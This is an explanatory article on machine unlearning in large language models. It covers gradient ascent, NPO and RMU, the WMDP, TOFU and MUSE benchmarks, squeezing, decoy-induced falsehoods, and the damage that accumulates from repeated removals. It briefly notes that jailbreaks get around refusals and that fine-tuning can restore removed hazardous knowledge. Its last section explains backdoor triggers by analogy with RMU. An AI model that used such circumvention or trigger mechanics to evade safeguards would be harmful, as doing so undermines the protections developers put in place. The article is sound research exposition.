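# Side effects and spurious associations from repeated unlearning in large language models

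## What unlearning does and what counts as a side effect

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015. Most early work was meant to satisfy privacy law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand that their data be deleted even after a company has trained a model on it. Researchers have since applied unlearning to large language models and to much broader targets, such as copyrighted novels, toxic language, or knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

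Removing something from a language model tends to change other things as well. A side effect is any unintended change caused by the removal. The model may lose harmless facts related to the removed material, or it may start producing nonsense whenever a certain harmless word appears. Developers often remove material more than once, so the damage can build up.

### What there is to change in a language model

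A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ is therefore a product over the answer's tokens:

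$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \prod_i \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, often billions of them. In training, developers adjust them to lower the loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, on the training text. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, any probability the forbidden answer loses goes to other answers.

The model passes a prompt through dozens of layers to produce the final scores. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation (also "hidden state" or "activation"), and passes it to the next layer. The representation depends on context, so "virus" has a different one in a sentence about influenza than in a sentence about email attachments. The model uses largely the same weights for every topic, so a change that disrupts one topic can also affect others.

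### Why remove knowledge after training

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the weaknesses of two alternatives to unlearning dangerous knowledge. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users get around refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks. Developers can also filter hazardous texts out of the training data, but a customer with permission to fine-tune the model (to train it a little further on their own data) can put the knowledge back. Unlearning just before release would address both problems, at least for models that stay on the company's servers, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has.

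Deciding exactly what to remove is harder. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest includes general biology, which the model should keep, and the highest includes a recipe for smallpox, which it should not provide. They try to remove the middle level, which is expert material such as methods for reconstructing viruses from genetic sequences. Much of this material has legitimate uses, so even a perfectly targeted removal would make the model less useful to some users.

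### The two-part objective

Most methods share one basic form. The developer assembles a forget set, meaning texts or questions that represent what is to go, and a retain set, meaning texts or questions that hold the rest of the model's abilities in place. Training then minimises a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

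The number $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight given to preservation relative to removal. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives this form with a forget term that trains the model towards a chosen substitute answer, such as "I don't know" or the original text with distinctive names replaced (one Harry Potter experiment changed "Quidditch" to "Skyball"). A September 2026 survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues), still describes most optimisation-based methods this way, with an optional penalty for moving too far from the original model.

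The formula has no term for anything that lies in neither set, and many side effects arise from this omission. A retain set is only a sample, usually a small one, of everything the model can do. The developer has to hope that preserving the abilities in the sample will preserve the others too.

Methods differ mainly in the forget term. Gradient ascent, the oldest of the three that matter most here, runs ordinary training backwards:

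$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{forget set}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of each forget-set answer, which has no lower limit, so training never converges. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that in a toy classifier, an example the model has already forgotten still produces a gradient of roughly constant size, so each further step moves the model about as far as the last. In their experiments with gradient ascent alone, performance on everything else soon fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

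Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats each forget-set answer as a dispreferred response and compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y|x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the answer's current probability as a fraction of its original one. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{forget set}}\left[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\right]$$

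This also pushes forget-set answers down, but it eases off on those that have already fallen far below their original probability. The added 1 inside the logarithm gives the loss a floor. The easing off shows in the gradient, which equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each example:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta}$$

At the start the two models agree and $W = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, an answer at a tenth of its original probability still gets a weight of about 0.89, and the weight drops to about 0.18 only when the answer has become ten billion times less likely. Ratios of that size do occur, because the probability of a whole answer is a long product of probabilities. The weight therefore slows unlearning only gently, and as $\beta$ approaches zero this effect disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For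 a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, leaves the answer probabilities alone and works inside the network. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the contrast, NPO operates in output space while RMU modifies hidden representations directly. Its two terms are

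$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \right\|^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a forget-set text of $L_f$ tokens, $x_r$ is a retain-set text of $L_r$ tokens, and $M(t)$ is the representation of token $t$ at one chosen layer. The unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ has a random direction, drawn once and then fixed, and $c$ sets the norm of the target $c\mathbf{u}$. The forget term moves the representation of every token in the hazardous texts towards this same meaningless target, while the retain term keeps the representations of ordinary text close to those in the original model. Li and colleagues chose a target with a large norm because, in their experiments,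 later layers had difficulty processing large activations from early layers. They found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough.

The forget term applies to every token in a hazardous passage. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU this way, as pushing the representations of forget-tokens to a predetermined random vector. A forget-token is any word or word piece in the forget set, including "the", "sample" and "temperature" as well as the name of a pathogen. Only the retain term counteracts this push on ordinary words.

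### The tests that later sections rely on

*The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper that introduced RMU, also introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of expert-written questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four answer choices. The set has 4,157 questions in one version of the paper and 3,668 in the conference version. Unlearning experiments use the biology and cybersecurity parts, and success means a score near 25 per cent, the rate of random guessing. Researchers usually also test the model on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge across many academic subjects, where the score should not change.

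RMU looks very good on this pair of tests. In the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, it lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2, while MMLU fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still describes RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented the knowledge to be removed. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, trained models on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors. They tested for side effects with questions increasingly distant from the target: first about the other fictional authors, then about real authors, then about general facts about the world.

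*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. For the novels, the retain set comes from a fan wiki, so unlearning should remove the books but keep the kind of thing fans write about them. *MUSE* scores six properties. Three concern the removed material: whether the model can recite it, whether the model can answer questions about it, and whether an outsider can tell that it was in the training data. The other three are how useful the model remains, how well it tolerates large forget sets, and how well it tolerates successive removals.

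### Lost knowledge, spurious associations and accumulation

"The model got worse" can describe quite different events, and they call for different tests.

Lost knowledge is the most obvious side effect. A harmless question is a knowledge hole if the original model answered it well and the unlearned model answers it badly. Li and colleagues found an early example with RMU. The overall MMLU score barely moved, but accuracy on its virology and computer security questions dropped sharply, and they judged that the method unlearns too much. Their choice of retain set is a likely reason. They had collected harmless biology and security texts for it, but RMU worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the forget set, since closely related texts risked teaching the removed knowledge back. They therefore used general encyclopedia articles, so the training did not specifically preserve knowledge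 of harmless virology.

A spurious association is a link that the model did not have before unlearning and that has no basis in fact, such as a harmless word that now triggers nonsensical output. The model's knowledge may still be intact. To check, evaluators can ask both the original and the unlearned model the same question with and without the suspect word. If only the unlearned model fails, and only when the word is present, unlearning has introduced a spurious association. Evaluators who test only one wording of each question would misclassify this failure as lost knowledge.

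Accumulation is the growth of either kind of damage over a sequence of removals. Two removals that each lower accuracy by one point on their own may together lower it by two, in which case the accumulation is simple addition. They may also lower it by five, because the first removal changed the network that the second one acts on. This extra damage is called cascading degradation. A decline in accuracy over ten removals does not by itself demonstrate it. Demonstrating it requires also running the later removal on a fresh copy of the original model and comparing the damage.

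### The model that never had the material

A side effect is a departure from what the removal should have produced, so there has to be some account of what it should have produced. The standard answer is the retrained model: take the original training data, leave out the forget set, and train again from scratch. Ideal unlearning would give a model that nobody could tell apart from this one. Because training involves chance, the formal version compares probabilities. Take any set $R$ of possible models. Let $P_{\text{retrain}}(R)$ be the probability that retraining without the forget set produces a model in $R$, and $P_{\text{unlearn}}(R)$ the probability that the unlearning procedure does. The definition requires, for every choice of $R$,

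$$P_{\text{retrain}}(R) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P_{\text{unlearn}}(R) + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that the two procedures are nearly interchangeable.

Retraining a large language model is far too expensive, which is why people want unlearning. TOFU gets around this by introducing the material to be forgotten in a small final round of fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues could therefore fine-tune a second model on, say, 180 of the 200 invented authors and use it as the reference. They measure forgetting with a statistical test of whether the relative probabilities the unlearned model assigns to true and false answers follow the same distribution as the reference model's.

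By this standard, a model can forget too much. A retrained model assigns the missing text about the same probability as any other unfamiliar text of its kind. If the unlearned model assigns it a far lower probability, it differs from the reference, and Lee and colleagues point out that the abnormally high loss reveals that the text was once in the training data. The standard also allows some collateral loss. A model that never had the virology papers would presumably be worse at neighbouring harmless questions too, so those gaps do not count against the method. It is much harder to see how leaving some papers out of the training data could make a model break down at a common word. Spurious associations are therefore faults on almost any account, but whether lost knowledge is a fault depends on how much one decides the model should lose.

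The retrained model is a good standard for undoing the effect of particular data, but a much weaker one for removing a capability. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate terms for these two goals. "Untraining" means reversing the effect of having trained on particular examples, so the reference is a model trained on everything except those examples. "Unlearning" means removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, so the reference is a model trained without any examples of it, including those outside the forget set.

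Untraining and unlearning can have completely different results. Suppose the forget set holds three pages on a technique that a thousand other pages in the training data also describe. A model retrained without the three pages could describe the technique just as well, so correct untraining changes almost nothing. Correct unlearning, in their sense, requires a large change. A privacy request normally calls for untraining, while removing knowledge of bioweapons calls for unlearning.

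For the second type, the reference model often cannot be obtained, even in principle. Nobody can list every page that contributed to a model's knowledge of virology, and the forget set may contain texts that the model never trained on. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to concepts for which some well-defined part of the data could be left out, and exclude more general abilities that arise from many kinds of example. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds that capabilities emerge from combinations of knowledge, some of it individually harmless. A model might reconstruct a forbidden chemical synthesis from ordinary chemistry that everyone wanted it to keep.

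WMDP experiments therefore do without a retrained model and aim for a score of 25 per cent, which is a usable target but a different kind of standard. A model with a good general education in biology and no hazardous training might beat 25 per cent by ruling out silly options, while a model wrecked by careless removal would also score 25 per cent. The target also doesn't specify how the model should behave on anything else. In practice, researchers who study hazardous knowledge measure side effects against the original model and count any drop on harmless questions as damage. This is stricter than comparing against a retrained model, so figures from WMDP and TOFU do not mean quite the same thing.

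Most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both jobs, and the word has that wide sense in what follows.

### Why developers remove more than once

The accumulation of side effects matters in practice because developers will probably have to carry out more than one removal, and Barez and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. The most familiar is that requests arrive over time. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the GDPR's 30-day limit. If Bob asks for deletion 31 days after Alice, the operator cannot wait to handle both requests together. It has to remove Alice's data first and then run Bob's removal on the resulting model.

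The boundaries of hazardous knowledge are hard to state in advance, so a team may have to unlearn it in several rounds even without a stream of individual removal requests. For example, a team might remove what it believes is the dangerous part of virology, then write a new forget set after testers find another route to the same capability. Barez and colleagues compare the problem to writing a reward function in reinforcement learning, where designers often discover what they failed to specify only when an agent exploits the gap.

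Barez and colleagues also report that current methods usually achieve only partial unlearning, with some loss of performance. For example, after unlearning with RMU, the larger model, Mixtral, still scored 34.0 per cent on WMDP biology, well above chance. A developer who wants to remove the remaining knowledge has to run unlearning again on a model that the first attempt has already degraded.

The $k$-th removal minimises $\mathcal{L}_k = \mathcal{L}_k^{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_k^{\text{retain}}$, starting from the weights left by removal $k-1$. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which the earlier forget sets are no longer available at that point and successive updates can interfere with one another. Where the law allows it, saving up requests and removing them in one batch would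 avoid some of these problems, and Barez and colleagues list whether developers should do so as an open question. Li and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they alternated between biology and cybersecurity updates within one run. However, Liu and colleagues cite early experiments in which removing material in sequence worked better than removing it all at once.

Repetition also changes what the retain term preserves. In RMU, this term keeps the model's representations of ordinary text close to those of a frozen copy. If the developer makes that copy from the current model, as would be natural in a second round, the retain term preserves the damage from the first round along with everything else.

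## How suppressing or replacing an answer produces wrong ones

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the forbidden answer, so the total probability of the other answers rises. Softmax determines which of them gain most. For a single token, the full calculation is short.

### One step of gradient ascent

Let $z_i$ be the score of token $i$, $p_i$ its probability after softmax, and $y$ the token to suppress. The derivative of $\log p_y$ with respect to $z_y$ is $1 - p_y$, and with respect to any other score $z_i$ it is $-p_i$. To lower $\log p_y$, training moves the scores the opposite way, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

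$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

Each rival's score rises in proportion to the probability that rival already had. The effect on any two rivals $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \frac{p_i}{p_j}\, e^{\eta(p_i - p_j)}$$

The most likely alternative to the target answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other alternatives. Removing the target and rescaling the remaining probabilities would leave the ratios between them unchanged.

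Suppose a prompt asks where an author was born. The model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the correct city, 0.30 to a second city, 0.08 to a third, and 0.02 to the first word of an admission that it does not know. The table shows how these probabilities change with $\eta = 1$. The last column shows what would happen if the correct city lost the same amount but the other options gained it in proportion to their original probabilities.

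| Next token | Before | After one step | After three steps | Same loss, shared in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct city | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Second city | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Third city | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Admission | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

After three steps, the model gives the wrong city a higher probability than it ever gave the right one, and the admission of ignorance has become less likely.

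Ren (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. Ren states that if only the model's final layer changes, the suppressed token's probability is guaranteed to fall and its most likely rival's is guaranteed to rise. Ren adds that the effect tends to be worse when the suppressed token was already unlikely. The same four probabilities illustrate why. Suppressing the 0.02 token frees very little probability, yet one step raises the leader from 0.60 to 0.69 and lowers the other two from 0.30 to 0.25 and from 0.08 to 0.05. Most of the leader's gain comes from answers that nobody tried to remove. Every forget-set answer becomes this unlikely if gradient ascent continues for long enough.

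Real training doesn't adjust the scores directly. It changes weights that also produce the scores for other prompts, so the example shows only the output layer's part. To first order, Ren writes the change in the log-probability of another prompt and answer $o$, caused by a training step on $u$, as

$$\Delta \log \pi(o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(o)\, \mathcal{K}(o,u)\, \mathcal{G}(u)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the push on the scores derived above, $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a weight change made for $u$ carries over to $o$, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for softmax making the probabilities sum to one. A badly squeezed answer can therefore also distort the answers to similar questions.

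The retain term raises probabilities while gradient ascent lowers them, but it may not cancel the squeeze. In Ren's calculation, the two effects cancel when they act on the same prompt with equal strength, but the retain set contains different texts from those being unlearned. Ren tested different contexts in a toy model with 16 tokens, where each token depends only on the one before it. Raising the probability of random sequences flattened the model's predictions. Raising some and lowering others in equal measure made the predictions more peaked, so the squeeze outweighed the flattening.

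### Where the probability goes in a language model

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, looked for the squeezing effect in whole answers. Their forget set covered a tenth of TOFU's fictional authors. Before unlearning, they had the model generate a range of answers to the forget-set questions and sorted these by probability into a top fifth, a middle two-fifths and a bottom two-fifths. A second language model rated how close in meaning each answer was to the original. The most probable answers were also the closest, which makes sense because a model that gives a sentence high probability usually gives its rewordings high probability too.

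They then tracked the three groups during unlearning. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the top group's probability rose at first as the target's fell. Gradient ascent soon damaged the model so badly that the top group's probability collapsed too, but under NPO it stayed higher. The NPO model's answers were almost as close in meaning to the originals as the top group had been, and much closer than answers from a model retrained without the forgotten authors.

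One example concerns an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, who "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO reduced the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06 and a standard measure of word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

Squeezing can therefore leave the model with a correct answer if the runner-up is a paraphrase of the removed one, or a false answer if the runner-up is a different city. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) had already noticed that a correct answer could survive in *Who's Harry Potter?*, an early attempt to remove the Harry Potter novels from a model. Their model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with either "Ron" or "Hermione" almost every time, and they pointed out that lowering the probability of "Ron" would make "Hermione" the top choice.

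Li, Wang and colleagues call the NPO result "spurious unlearning", meaning that the scores indicate forgetting while the model still has the knowledge. This differs from a spurious association because the English-language answer involves no new link.

Their correction suppresses the model's most likely alternatives along with the target. In the token-level version, a share $\lambda$ of the push is spread over the $k$ most likely tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If $q_i$ is token $i$'s part of that share, an alternative's score changes by $\eta(p_i - \lambda q_i)$ instead of $\eta p_i$. In the birthplace example, with $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the second city's score would rise by 0.13 instead of 0.30, and the correct city's would fall by 0.23 instead of 0.40. This weakens the squeeze but doesn't reverse it, since the second city's score would fall only if $\lambda$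 were above 0.90, the combined probability of the top two. The other version samples complete answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. In their measurements, both versions lowered the target and the top group of alternatives together.

The benefit of sampling varies. With a tenth of the TOFU authors removed from Llama 3.1 8B, the sampling version scored 0.64 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, against 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for the retrained model. With a twentieth removed, the scores were 0.60, 0.53 and 0.62. On WMDP, MMLU accuracy was 54 per cent after the sampling version, 44 after NPO and 55 after RMU. These scores don't rule out wrong answers, because probability pushed off the paraphrases also has to move to other responses, and nothing in the objective steers it towards an admission of ignorance.

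### Why gradient ascent runs away and NPO slows down

Ordinary training slows as the model learns the answer, because each step raises the correct token's score by $\eta(1 - p_y)$, which approaches 0 as $p_y$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers the score by the same amount, so its updates are small while the model still gives the answer confidently and grow towards their maximum as the answer disappears. Zhang and colleagues saw this in their toy classifier, where the gradient did not fade.

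Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace the problem to what they call the inverse confidence term:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_y = \frac{1}{p_y}\, \nabla_\theta\, p_y$$

The gradient of $p_y$ with respect to the target's output score is $p_y(1 - p_y)$, which shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes unlikely. Dividing by $p_y$ leaves $1 - p_y$, which approaches 1 instead.

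To measure the consequences, they defined the G-effect, which estimates how much each unlearning step helps or harms the model on a given set of data $D$:

$$e^{(t)} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(D; \theta^{(t)})^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta^{(t)})$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the model's ordinary loss on $D$, and $t$ counts the steps. A small step of size $\eta$ changes that loss by about $-\eta\, e^{(t)}$, so a negative G-effect means the model is getting worse on $D$. Unlearning is meant to do this only on the forget set, so a negative G-effect on any other data is damage.

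Wang and colleagues computed the G-effect on the forget set and on other data while Llama-2-7B unlearned 5 per cent of the TOFU authors over about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set fell from near zero to about $-3.5 \times 10^5$, and the G-effect on the other data followed a curve of similar size and shape. Both were most negative between steps 20 and 40. They later returned towards zero, but the G-effect describes one step at a time and the damage adds up, so this only means that later steps did little additional harm. The effects were much larger in the early layers than in the middle and late ones. Wang and colleagues locate general knowledge in the early layers, so they take this as a sign that gradient ascent distorts it.

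The figure of $-3.5 \times 10^5$ is useful mainly for comparing methods and can't be read as a loss of accuracy. Changes in the output scores alone can't produce it, since no single token's score moves by more than $\eta$ in a step. Part of it probably arises because a failing model has steep gradients on the retained data too.

The effects were much smaller under NPO and faded sooner. Wang and colleagues found that the average weight $W$ in NPO's gradient fell quickly from 1 to near 0. NPO also tended to give more weight to examples whose removal did little harm to other data, though with many exceptions. The effect on other data was still negative, so NPO still needed a retain term.

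$W$ scales the whole update for an answer, so every rival still gains in proportion to its own probability. NPO therefore slows the shift of probability to rivals without changing how it is divided among them. This fits the finding that paraphrases kept their gains under NPO, which stops before the general collapse that eventually erases those gains under gradient ascent.

Wang and colleagues also tried making the push fade again as a token's probability falls, by weighting each token's term by a power of that probability. With a power of 1, the push on the target's score is again $p_y(1-p_y)$. In the 5 per cent TOFU test with Llama-2-7B, where every method also had a retain term, this weighted gradient ascent kept the benchmark's utility score at 0.64, close to the original 0.63. NPO reduced it to 0.53 and plain gradient ascent to zero.

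Runaway training produces nonsense more often than false answers. In the TOFU experiments of Li, Wang and colleagues, a model unlearned with gradient ascent answered a question about an author's parents by repeating "always" until it reached the length limit. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, describe the stages leading up to this in OPT-1.3B, a small model from which they tried to remove harmful answers. After about 200 batches, the loss on those answers had passed 60, which for a single token means a probability of around $10^{-26}$. The model still gave harmful answers, but they were different ones. Squeezing would explain this, although Yao and colleagues did not test for it. After about 1,000 batches, the model answered the same prompts with only blank space.

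In another of their failed runs, the model also failed on harmless questions. It repeated "### Answer:" when asked which language all Europeans speak, and it answered a question about obesity with the fluent but false claim that China has more than half of the world's population. A model this small makes such errors even without unlearning, so a single example is weak evidence that unlearning caused the error.

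### Training the model to give a substitute answer

Lowering an answer's score does not control which answer replaces it, so some methods choose the replacement and train the model to produce it. This is ordinary training on a new target $s$. Each update raises the score of $s$ by $\eta(1 - p_s)$ and lowers the score of every other token $i$ by $\eta p_i$. The updates shrink as $p_s$ approaches 1.

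In the birthplace example, three steps of size 1 towards the admission of ignorance raise its probability from 0.02 to 0.47. The correct city falls to 0.23, the second city to 0.20, and the third ends at 0.10. This is far better than the result of gradient ascent, which left the admission at 0.01 and the second city at 0.84. But the correct city is still more likely than the other two, so a questioner who rules out the admission, for instance by insisting on a choice between cities, may well get the original answer back.

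The best-known early version used invented facts. Eldan and Russinovich wanted Llama-2-7B to continue passages from Harry Potter as a model that had never read them would. They got their training targets in two ways. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the novels and compared its scores with the original's:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\, \text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

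ReLU keeps positive differences and sets negative ones to zero, so the formula penalises only the tokens that extra training on the novels made more likely. In the second step, GPT-4 compiled about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". The original model was then trained to predict in the original text what it had predicted in the text with these replacements.

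After 120 training steps with Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning procedure, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had dropped from 0.22 to zero, and that of "the" had risen from 0.09 to 0.57. Scores on general benchmarks fell by at most about two percentage points. But the model now stated that "Harry Potter is a British actor, writer, and director" and that his two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". An early version of the procedure trained the model to continue "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is" with "Jon". This made its completions inconsistent until Eldan and Russinovich stopped penalising repeated names.

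These falsehoods are new associations, but the training created them by design. Yao and colleagues objected at the time that it is better for a model to give no answer than an incorrect one. They also used random substitutes, pairing harmful prompts with responses to unrelated questions, but they accepted unrelated or unreadable replies as the result.

Later methods often substitute some form of "I don't know" for the original answer. The new link from a name to a refusal is also artificial, but it doesn't assert anything false about the person. The model can still retain the old answer, though. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, which TOFU introduced as preference optimization, and found that it removed knowledge only in the early steps and could then reinforce it. In their 5 per cent TOFU test on Llama-2-7B, a measure of how readily the original answers could be extracted rose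 from 0.77 to 0.84. Gradient ascent reduced this measure to zero but also destroyed the model's other abilities.

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) mixes the two approaches, combining gradient ascent on each forget-set answer with training on several harmless answers. For TOFU, these are the most similar retain-set answers, or "I don't know" where nothing is similar enough. With OPT-2.7B, the best setting raised the statistical match to a model never trained on the forget set from 0.05 to 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. With Llama-2-7B, no setting did better than plain gradient ascent, which scored 0.007.

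Old answers generally survive unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that even gradient ascent sets the model on a new path rather than reversing its original training, and leaves its internal representations largely intact.

### Consistent falsehoods or noise

A model that answers wrongly after unlearning may be guessing, or it may have learned a particular falsehood. Guessing spreads probability roughly evenly over the wrong options, while a learned falsehood concentrates it on one.

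Unlearning may not be the cause in either case. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that false answers about forgotten people may come from the earlier fine-tuning, and that a retrained model may also invent answers.

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurements. The researchers removed knowledge of ten historical people from Llama-3.1-8B, two at a time. In one method, a successor to the Harry Potter technique, they had the model write passages about unrelated people, inserted the target's name, and trained the model on the result. Because they knew the decoy details in advance, they could check whether the model had adopted them.

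Each multiple-choice question had five options, including the correct answer and a decoy from the training passages. The average probability of the decoy rose from 0.03 before unlearning to 0.29 after it, above the 0.20 expected from pure guessing. It reached 0.46 for one pair of people but only 0.11 for another. The model still chose the correct answer 37 per cent of the time, down from 74. Another method in the same study, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options, gave the decoys exactly 0.20, the same as guessing.

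Some decoys became preferred answers, but the effect was uneven, and the average is not far above chance. Language models' general tendency to invent answers can't easily explain the rise, because the original model almost never chose these options.

When asked yes-or-no questions about the forgotten people, the decoy-trained model always answered "Yes", whether the proposed fact was true, a decoy from training, or a falsehood it had never seen. The original model already leaned towards agreement, but it had correctly rejected about 70 per cent of the decoys and 52 per cent of the other falsehoods. The decoy-trained model had learned a link from the name to "Yes", rather than a consistent false account of the person's life, since it would accept both Rantzau and Geneva as the same person's birthplace. Questions without the name did not always get a "Yes", so the name itself was the trigger,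 much as a harmless forget-token can be. "Yes" answers also became more common as unlearning got stronger. Across training settings, their rate had a correlation of 0.84 with how well the method hid the original facts in open questions.

Sun and colleagues also counted how often each model responded to those open questions that it had no information. The decoy-trained model did so 9 per cent of the time and the NPO model never did, although NPO had clearly changed its answers. This matches the birthplace example, where suppressing an answer makes an admission of ignorance no more likely.

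Shah, Hu and Le (2025) ran a broader but less specific test in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*. They unlearned Harry Potter and facts about US senators from four models, using either the Harry Potter technique or gradient ascent with a retain term. A panel of language models, calibrated against human judgements, sorted the replies into factual, non-factual (plausible but incorrect) and hallucinated. For a fact with an average number of connections to others in its domain, gradient ascent cut the odds of a factual reply by a factor of about 7.6. It raised the odds of a hallucinated reply by only about 20 per cent, so plausible errors apparently replaced most of the lost facts.

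Facts with more connections were less likely to draw a hallucinated reply before unlearning, but more likely to after gradient ascent. Shah and colleagues describe the replacement answers as confident fabrications, but their hallucination category also includes incoherent and off-topic text, so it can't separate definite falsehoods from noise. They asked each question in four different ways, but scoring the replies by category doesn't show whether the same false answer came back each time.

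Decoy training can also create falsehoods about things outside the forget set. One of the ten people in the study by Sun and colleagues was born in Rantzau, a village in northern Germany, and one of the decoy passages replaced Germany with the United States. When the researchers later asked the unlearned model where Rantzau is, without mentioning the person, it placed the village in New York State.

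## How words from the removed material come to trigger failures

After decoy training, a forgotten person's name was enough to make the model answer "Yes". Words from the removed material can also trigger failures in a model that was never trained on a substitute answer, even when the question is unrelated to the removed topic. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang Huu-Tien and colleagues explain this by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack.

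### Unlearning as an accidental backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model by adding altered examples to its training data. Each one pairs a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with the output the attacker wants. The other examples are normal, so the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger.

RMU's training data has much the same structure. The forget-set passages correspond to the altered examples, the random vector to the attacker's output, and the retain set to the normal data. Formally, a backdoor attack applies a function $T$ that puts the trigger into the input and a function $\Omega$ that assigns the attacker's target. For the representation $\mathbf{z}^f$ of a forget-set text, RMU uses

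$$T(\mathbf{z}^f) = \mathbf{z}^f, \qquad \Omega(\mathbf{z}^f_{\text{ref}}) = c\,\mathbf{u}$$

$T$ changes nothing, because the trigger words are already in the text.

Neither term of RMU's loss specifies which feature of a hazardous passage should trigger the change. Suppose that nearly every forget-set passage mentions SARS-CoV-2 and no retain-set article does. A model can then reach a low loss on both sets either by reacting to the name alone or by recognising dangerous virology. These two behaviours differ only on texts that neither set represents, such as a harmless question that mentions the virus.

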